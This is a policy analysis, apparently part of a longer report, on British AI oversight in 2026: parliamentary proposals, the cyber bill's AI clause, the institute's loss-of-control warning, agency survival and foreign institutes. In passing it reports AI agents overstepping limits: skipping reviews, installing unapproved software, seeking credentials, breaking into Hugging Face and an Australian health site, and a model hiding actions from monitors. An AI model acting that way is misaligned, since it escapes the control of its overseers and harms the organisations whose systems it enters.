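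In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers from several parties, called for a new AI law. According to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, the committee found that developers dealt with the institute voluntarily, and that no British regulator had the power to test an AI system before release or to block one that posed unacceptable risks. It proposed a single independent oversight body, established by statute, that could write codes of practice and impose sanctions. The committee also wanted to ban some uses of AI, such as subliminal techniques. The new body's remit would be much wider than the institute's, covering how employers, police forces and public services use AI as well as what frontier models can do.

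Narayan said in his October speech that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo, who works on British policy at the Ada Lovelace Institute, pointed out that ministers said in the accompanying announcement that they would "consider" stronger protections, "explore" changes to a bill and "look at" the reporting of near misses. She told ITPro that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. A week later the government proposed a clause, in a bill on another subject, that would give it some power over AI.

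### The cyber bill and its AI clause

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates 2018 regulations that require operators of essential services, such as energy, water, transport and health care, to protect their computer systems. As introduced in November 2025, it extended the rules to medium and large data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and suppliers that regulators designate as "critical", according to Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025). These organisations would have to report a significant incident within 24 hours of discovering it and provide a fuller report within 72 hours. Regulators could fine them for serious breaches in proportion to their turnover, and the technology secretary could order specific measures in response to a threat to national security. The bill did not target AI developers when it was introduced.

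Some MPs and peers tried to use the bill to control AI directly. In May Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the human rights committee, proposed emergency powers to shut down data centres or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk. Data centres would have had to install shutdown equipment and hold regular emergency exercises, but could have challenged a shutdown in the High Court, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Eleven MPs, including a former Conservative science minister, supported the proposal. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the House of Lords. The government resisted, saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*.

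Ministers had a point, because a switch would not stop models running abroad or downloaded copies. But the campaigners who backed Sobel's amendment had the narrower aim of stopping attacks launched from data centres in Britain, which a switch could do.

Cases such as that summer's break-in at Hugging Face prompted Lord Tarassenko to propose three amendments on statutory powers for the institute. Lord Birt wanted a single Office for Cyber Resilience to replace the many sector regulators, but the government opposed him. The government put forward 64 amendments of its own, according to Mondaq.

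The government's AI clause followed on 19 October. It was meant to help officials understand how cyber incidents involving AI happen and prevent a repeat, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The details would come later, after consultation with industry, in secondary legislation, which ministers make under powers in an act and Parliament can usually approve or reject but not change.

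Two writers described the clause very differently. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) wrote that it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their platforms and make developers test their models, with sanctions for those that did not comply. The power would apply to companies anywhere in the world, and a developer could become subject to it as a critical supplier if, for example, a British energy company used its model. Miller's opinion piece *Cyber security*, written after MPs had debated the bill, described a power to gather information when the "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident.

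The two descriptions are compatible if Miller's condition triggers an investigation and Smith's demands are the means of carrying it out. If an electricity network used an agent built on an American model, and the agent changed settings nobody had asked it to touch and blacked out a town, the network would have to report the incident. Officials could then ask how the agent had escaped supervision, and on Smith's reading they could question the American developer, inspect its systems and require it to run tests. If it refused, they could penalise it. If the developer had published its model's weights for anyone to download, it might never have heard of the network, and a fine would be hard to collect if it had no British business.

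The clause gives these powers to the government, not the institute. Officials would need people who could work out why an agent had misbehaved, and the institute is the obvious place to find them. It was already working with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyberattacks, on how to respond to incidents involving agents. The Cabinet Office warned that such an incident could unfold faster and more widely than the emergencies governments are designed to handle. But the institute's help would come after something had gone wrong, and the bill would not entitle it to see a model before release.

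In November the bill returned to the House of Commons with the Lords' additions. It was still not law at the start of December, when the government promised to pass it and to add a commitment to review whether the rules should cover government services. A cyberattack had just forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays pensions and benefits, to take some services offline.

### Too much power or too little

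Smith argued that the clause could cost Britain access to the best models. Britain has no general-purpose AI developer of its own, she wrote, so it depends on American and Chinese models for defence as well as business. On 22 October governments and companies had shut down websites after AI models uncovered critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate 70% of websites use. Defenders have to find and repair such flaws before attackers use them, so a British company that receives a new model months late is at a disadvantage. She cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union, compared with the United States.

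These figures support her objection less than they seem to. Developers held back the 7% when Britain had no law on frontier models, so something other than such a law must have caused those delays. The EU has an AI act and its figure is only four points higher, though it also differs from Britain in other ways. A power that officials can use only after an incident also gives developers little reason to delay a launch. Her objection would be stronger if ministers later wrote rules that apply before any incident.

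She also complained about the timing. The government had introduced the clause at the last stage at which peers could make substantial changes, which left about one day for scrutiny. The Commons debate supports this complaint. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP to whom Peter Kyle had written about the institute's renaming, asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, and according to Miller, he replied that he might have to write to her.

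Miller thought the clause too weak. He argued that a company that never monitors its AI agents has no oversight to lose, so it might fall outside the definition. His own company, HelmGuard, had begun monitoring its agents and found them changing colleagues' code, skipping required reviews and installing unapproved software. One agent tried to fetch secret credentials from HelmGuard's live systems, but the company's defences stopped it. All this happened 50 to 100 steps into long tasks, when a person was unlikely to be watching. Because the attempt caused no incident, HelmGuard could choose whether to report it.

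This is the more serious objection, because near misses provide evidence of danger with the least harm. Aviation authorities collect reports of planes that almost collided for the same reason. The security company Palo Alto Networks opposed heavy-handed regulation but made a related point. Its British policy director, Carla Baker, told Muncaster that a duty to report incidents would work only if companies monitored their agents while they were running. An OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government health website, and it took months for anyone to detect and disclose this.

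Judging by its published terms, the bill would also have done little about the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents belonged to an American developer that was testing them, and the victim was another American company. No British hospital or power station was involved, so there would probably have been no British incident to investigate.

### Why the select committee wanted a separate regulator

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, contains a much fuller set of proposals. Its full title includes "AI safety and security", although the government had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name in 2025. The committee's eleven MPs, who come from three parties, made an economic case for regulation. They calculated from international estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger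 after ten years, but argued that people and businesses would not adopt AI they did not trust.

The committee praised the institute but did not think voluntary cooperation was enough. A developer could still withhold an unreleased model, keep an incident quiet, or do nothing when government testers judged its model less safe than it did. Such disagreements had received less discussion than access. For example, the institute might receive a model two weeks before release, find that it helps novices write malicious software, and recommend a delay. The company could reply that its own threshold is higher and that a rival already sells something similar. Even though the institute had full access, the company would still decide whether to delay the release.

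Developers had told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But each company applied its own safety threshold and judged for itself whether its models met it, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* bill summary. Former employees described commercial pressure, as well as contracts and financial penalties that discouraged staff from raising concerns.

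The committee identified ten gaps in British law and asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Its proposals would divide the work among four groups.

| Who | What they would do | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers, who answer to Parliament | Decide which harms are unacceptable and how much risk to allow | No agreed definitions or thresholds |
| AI Security Institute | Supply technical evidence | Does so when developers cooperate |
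| New regulator | Require independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training and testing, delay or forbid a release, suspend a service | Does not exist |
| Developers | Submit safety assessments before high-risk releases; report incidents and near misses | No general duty to do either |

The LabourList contributor had wanted the institute to be the regulator, and there is a case for that. The institute already employs the specialists, who are scarce and expensive, and a new regulator would compete for them. There is also a precedent, since the American car safety agency both tests and regulates.

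The committee preferred to keep the institute separate from the regulator. It wrote that the institute's work had depended on voluntary cooperation and on its ability to attract talent, and that the government must protect both. A developer that finds its model hiding actions from its monitors can now ask the institute for help without risking a ban. If the same officials could stop the release, its lawyers would advise it to say as little as possible. Scientists may also prefer research to enforcement. Separation also lets ministers and the regulator make the political judgement about acceptable risk while the institute keeps to measurement.

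However, separating the institute from the regulator would encourage developers to be candid only if the institute could withhold some of its findings. The committee wanted the institute's evidence to inform decisions about limits. A developer would gain nothing by confiding in an institute that had to pass on every finding, but the regulator would need its own testers if the institute passed on none. Parliament would have to specify in the bill which findings the institute must share, and this would be one of the hardest parts to write.

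A regulator's powers over training would also reach few of the most advanced models. The MPs noted that companies based in the United States and China develop most of them, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Google DeepMind, based in London, is the main exception. A British regulator could forbid the sale of the other models in Britain but could not pause a training run in California. The committee therefore also asked for an international convention on AI safety and began collecting evidence on how Britain could secure one in 2027, when it chairs the G20 group of large economies.

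The committee can only recommend, and the government normally has two months to reply. Others also asked for a law. On 19 November Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP from Wales, led a Commons debate and argued that regulation had fallen behind the technology, according to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*. The same month Dario Amodei of Anthropic published a second essay on pacing the frontier, proposing principles for legislation, including risk assessments, audits and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026).

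### The letter to the prime minister

On 29 November the institute wrote to Andy Burnham, who had been prime minister since July. The next day he read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees, and asked the institute to publish it.

The letter was about AI companies using AI to build their next models. The institute found that this was accelerating but called it "highly uncertain" how far it would go, and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement, known as recursive self-improvement. It concluded, in a passage quoted in full in LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, that if nothing changed, AI's abilities might grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though it again said it was highly uncertain. According to The Straits Times, the institute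 also wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence" they would be adequate for much more capable systems.

The institute can support the claim about safeguards with its own work, since by the end of 2025 it had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested. The claim that oversight may fall behind is a forecast that depends on whether AI will keep speeding up AI research. No test of a finished model can settle that, and the companies know more about it than the institute does. The institute was right to state its doubt twice, though newspapers gave more prominence to the warning. Loss of control had been in the institute's remit since 2023 and was missing from the 2025 press release on its new name, but it was now the subject of the institute's most prominent advice.

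Burnham also said that the speed and nature of the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. He added that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Investigators had not yet established who was responsible for the attack on the department. The increase in reports is hard to interpret, because organisations report more when a subject is in the news. Neither point is direct evidence about recursive self-improvement, since criminals can use an AI tool that remains fully under their control.

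Burnham then gave the institute three tasks, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. It was to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, offer its expertise to other countries that wanted help making frontier models safe, and support AI companies with independent evaluations of their models. Burnham would also chair a new cabinet committee on AI. He told the MPs that he had needed persuading in the summer to put an AI minister in the cabinet and was now "extremely relieved" that he had done so.

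The standards are meant to prepare for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which Burnham hopes the G20 will agree at its summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. He proposed four principles:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
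4. AI is a force for good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Twelve days earlier, the select committee had asked Parliament to require measures like the second and third by law. The first depends more on technical progress than on agreement, since the institute had just told Burnham that nobody had reliable evidence that existing methods would be adequate. The fourth is hard to combine with open-weight models, and Chinese companies publish many of the best ones.

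A compact would need the support of the United States, whose president in September dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), an Associated Press report. It would also take at least a year. Burnham accepted that the world could not wait for the summit, and spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about the pace of progress on the weekend before the hearing. On the day of the hearing, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, a voluntary step that no British official could have ordered.

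## How other science bodies and AI institutes have fared

The British and American institutes have each lasted about three years. Two cases are too few to tell whether a lack of powers helps a public body survive, but political scientists have studied hundreds of American agencies, and several other countries have set up AI institutes.

### How long American agencies last

American government agencies often close, though many people assume they last forever. In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, David Lewis (2002) counted 426 agencies that were created between 1946 and 1997 and appear in the government's official manual. By the close of 1997, 251 of them (59%) had ended. Lewis printed the share as 62%, but The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* gives the correct figure. In 1976, the political scientist Herbert Kaufman had found that only 27 of 421 American agencies had ended, but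 he looked only at agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973, so he missed any created and closed between those years.

Political change was one of the main reasons agencies ended. An agency was about 67% more likely to end in a given year if the president came from a different party than the one in office when it was created. The risk also roughly doubled when the president's party controlled Congress. Agencies that Congress created by statute were about half as likely to end in a given year as those the executive created.

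US AISI was in a weak position by these measures. A Democratic administration created it without a statute in 2023, when Republicans held the House of Representatives. From January 2025 it faced a Republican president and a Republican Congress. Multiplying Lewis's two effects suggests that its yearly risk of closure more than tripled.

Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, examined whether agencies last longer when Congress protects them from the president. He measured five protections:

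- creation by statute
- exemption from the president's power to reorganise agencies
- exemption from the usual White House review of budgets
- fixed terms for leaders
- limits on how many leaders can come from one party

Agencies with any of these protections tended to last longer. Lewis argued that protected agencies make policies closer to what Congress wants, so Congress has less reason to close them.

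He also found that regulators lasted longer than other agencies. Holding other factors constant, a regulatory agency had about a 48% chance of surviving for fifty years, compared with about 25% for a non-regulatory one. The table gives lifetimes for agencies with none of the other features he measured. (Lewis did not publish these figures, but they follow from his estimates.)

| Type of agency | Age by which half have ended | Chance of lasting three years |
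|---|---|---|
| Created by the executive, not a regulator | 10 years | 80% |
| Created by statute, not a regulator | 16 years | 88% |
| Created by the executive, regulator | 25 years | 93% |
| Created by statute, regulator | 40 years | 97% |

The American center belongs in the first row. Four in five such agencies last three years, so its survival to December 2026 is weak evidence that its lack of regulatory powers protected it.

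Regulators may last longer for reasons other than their powers. Congress may give powers mainly to agencies that already have strong support, and companies that have adapted to a regulator may not want to lose it. Lewis's data also cannot include the regulators that Congress refused to create. In 2024 no bill to license frontier models was close to passing, while 66 organisations defended a body that could only test and advise. A lack of powers can therefore help a body get started, even if it does not help it last.

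Lewis's figures apply only loosely to a small unit inside a larger agency. He left out advisory bodies, research institutions, and programmes too small to appear in the manual, so he would probably not have counted US AISI. Such a unit may be easier to close, since its parent department can reassign the staff without asking Congress. However, Lewis found little sign that agencies with their own line in the federal budget lasted longer than those without one.

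He also counted an agency as ended only if the government abolished it along with its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. An agency that only changed its name or moved to another department counted as a survivor. By this test the American center survived 2025, although Howard Lutnick gave it new tasks and dropped others. An agency can therefore lose much of its original purpose and still count as a survivor.

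Renaming an office and changing its tasks also avoids two problems with closing it. Carpenter and Lewis assume in *Political Learning from Rare Events* that politicians cannot easily reverse a closure and that a replacement costs money.

A statute would protect an institute less in Britain than in the United States. Repealing an American statute usually requires the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president, while a British government with a majority in the House of Commons can normally repeal one. Lewis cites earlier research which found that politicians in two-party parliamentary systems rely less on legal design and instead spread a policy's benefits widely and organise the people who gain from it. UK AISI has some protection of this kind, because university researchers receive its grants, the Home Office uses its work on crime, and developers use its findings to fix their safeguards.

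### The Office of Technology Assessment

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was established by statute, unlike the AI institutes, but it still closed. Congress created it in 1972 to give early warning of the good and bad effects of new technologies. Most proposals for new technology came from the executive branch, as did the experts who testified for them, so members wanted experts of their own. The office produced about 750 assessments, papers and other publications, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. It had no regulatory powers, and its reports set out options without recommending one.

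Congress designed the office to be neutral. Six senators and six representatives sat on its board, with equal numbers from each party, and the office could start a study only at the request of a committee chair, the board or its own director. The board could subpoena documents and witnesses, a power neither AI institute has.

Republicans won control of both chambers of Congress in the 1994 elections. Their leaders wanted to cut $200 million from the $2.4 billion that Congress spent on itself, according to AIP's *On the Edge* (1995). The Office of Technology Assessment had 190 employees and cost about $22 million, just under 1% of that budget. Congress ended the office's funding in 1995, apart from $3.6 million to close it down.

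Critics had complained for years that the Office of Technology Assessment duplicated other people's work. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for its budget, called its service "invaluable" but said that Congress's research service and its auditors could do the same studies. Defenders replied that the research service was busy answering members' questions and that the auditors were not scientists. Critics had raised very similar concerns when members first proposed the office, according to its report *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*. An advisory body will always find this objection hard to answer because many organisations can give advice, whereas only a drug regulator can legally approve a medicine.

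Others complained that the office was slow. Some studies took 18 months or more, and members had sometimes voted before the report arrived.

The most damaging charge was bias. An OTA study cast doubt on President Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against ballistic missiles. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused at least one OTA division of putting the goal of discrediting the shield ahead of balanced analysis. The director asked three experts to review the study, and they told him not to withdraw it, though Heritage described them as unsympathetic to missile defence. Rush Holt, a Democrat who served in Congress, later defended the study, saying the office had seen that the technology would not work as claimed.

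Whoever was right, the office's balanced board did not protect it from the accusation. Democrats had dominated Congress for most of the office's existence, so many Republicans saw it as an adviser to the Democrats. The AI institutes face a similar danger whenever they test something that a government has promised will work.

These complaints do not fully explain the closure. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet*, the new majority mainly wanted the moral authority to make deeper cuts elsewhere. Heritage said the office did "good work and useful work", but that closing it would make other government functions far easier to eliminate. AIP quoted a Congressional Quarterly article that called the office "an easy kill" because it had "no large, protective constituency". No company's profits depended on its decisions, and few voters would have noticed its absence. Its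 lack of regulatory powers probably made it easier to close.

The board had won the office supporters in both parties, and they nearly saved it, according to an article that Rep. Casten's office (2019) reposted. Amo Houghton, a Republican on the board, proposed cutting the office's budget from $22 million to $15 million and moving its remaining staff to the Congressional Research Service, but Congress did not adopt the plan.

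Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so the office still legally has its duties, board and subpoena power, but it has no money or staff. The House voted in 2019 to give it $6 million, but the final spending law left the money out. A statute can stop a president from closing an agency, but Congress can still decline to fund it, and this would also apply to the American AI center if Jay Obernolte's bill established it in law.

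Some of the Office of Technology Assessment's work eventually resumed elsewhere. In 2001 Congress told its auditors, now called the Government Accountability Office, to try a technology assessment, and they completed 16 between 2002 and 2019. The first appeared seven years after the Office of Technology Assessment closed. In 2019 the auditors opened a new office for science and technology and announced plans to expand its staff from 49 analysts to 140. An AI testing body that stopped work for seven years would have to rebuild almost everything, since UK AISI's estimate of how fast AI models' hacking skills were improving went out of date in two months.

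### The International Network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes formed in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its *Mission Statement* listed four areas for joint work that were "crucial to international AI safety", including research on the risks and capabilities of advanced systems.

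After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the change reflected the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The trade publication MLex pointed out the dropped word in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

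There was a practical case for the change. After the renamings in Britain and the United States, neither of the two oldest institutes had "Safety" in its name, and the French institute is called the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security. The new name describes a method, which governments can share even if they disagree about which harms matter. The name gives finance ministers no reason to fund the measurements, but the British government offered one in its announcement, arguing that public trust is vital to the adoption of AI.

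The network's work is technical. Testers can get different results from the same model if they use different settings, tools or scoring rules, as happened with the two published scores for o1's hacking skills in 2024. In 2026 the network published practices its members had agreed on for automated tests, along with questions they had not settled, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

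Members met again in Seoul that year, during a large machine-learning conference, and completed their first guide to good practice. The guide is for outside testers, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It explains how to define a test's purpose, choose a suitable benchmark, make results comparable, and get a model to perform at its best. Members plan to work on AI agents next.

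Three members also wrote about problems they had met:

- **Singapore** discussed how to test a whole product. A company's chatbot may combine a model with a search engine and customer records, so a test of the model alone can miss faults in the combination.
- **Canada** argued that testers should publish as much as possible about their aims and methods, but withhold details that would help someone build a weapon or break a safeguard.
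- **France** advised testers with little time or money to ask first which decision the work would inform, and what result would change it.

The French advice exposes a weakness in the British and American tests of 2024, because neither institute had decided what result should delay a release. The Canadian advice was awkward for the American center because it had stopped publishing its evaluations.

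In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Rebecca Finlay (2026), who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, called the network one of the "most tangible policy innovations" of the AI summits. She wants to link it to the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. Her praise is fair if the network is compared with the summits' declarations. But shared methods only help if testers get access to the models and publish the results, and the network cannot make companies or governments do either.

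### National institutes and the EU AI Office

Most of the other national institutes, like the British and American ones, are part of existing organisations and have no legal power over developers.

| Body | Where it sits | Legal basis | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body | Government decision, 2024 | None |
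| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Federal innovation department | Government decision, 2024 | None |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Nanyang Technological University | Government designated an existing research centre, 2024 | None |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Commission decision, 2024, with powers from the EU's AI Act | Can demand information, test models and seek fines |

Safety institutes in other countries have small budgets. Canada promised C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million a year, which is less than the American center's US$10 million. Singapore's government put S$50 million into a university's Digital Trust Centre in 2022, two years before the centre became the country's safety institute. South Korea has gone further in law with its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, which gives the science minister a legal basis for running a safety institute. The institute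 still does research and does not regulate.

The Canadian and Singaporean institutes still had "Safety" in their names in 2026, which suggests that the British and American name changes had a good deal to do with domestic politics.

The EU AI Office is the main exception to the pattern. The European Commission, the EU's executive, created it by its own decision, much as ministers created UK AISI. But the AI Act gives the Commission legal powers over developers of general-purpose models, which it exercises through the office. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, require changes, and restrict a model or take it off the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million for refusing to let the office test its model, whereas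 UK AISI had no power to compel access.

This arrangement also makes the powers harder to remove. The Commission could rename the office or reassign its staff, but the act gives the powers to the Commission itself. Removing them would require the European Parliament and the member governments to change the law.

The Commission could not fine these developers until August 2026, which fits the delay of two or three years that Michelle Donelan predicted in December 2023. Britain had tested more than 30 models by then.

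There has been too little enforcement in the EU so far to tell whether a testing body with regulatory powers gets better access or lasts longer. In October 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). A few days later about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents. They argued that voluntary commitments were not enough and wanted developers to keep frontier models off outside networks at first, under independent oversight.

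Virkkunen's claim is strongest for models on sale in Europe, which the act mainly covers. OpenAI was still testing its agents when they broke into Hugging Face. The scientists' proposal is aimed at that testing stage, but an international body could inspect tests inside American companies only if the US government allowed it.
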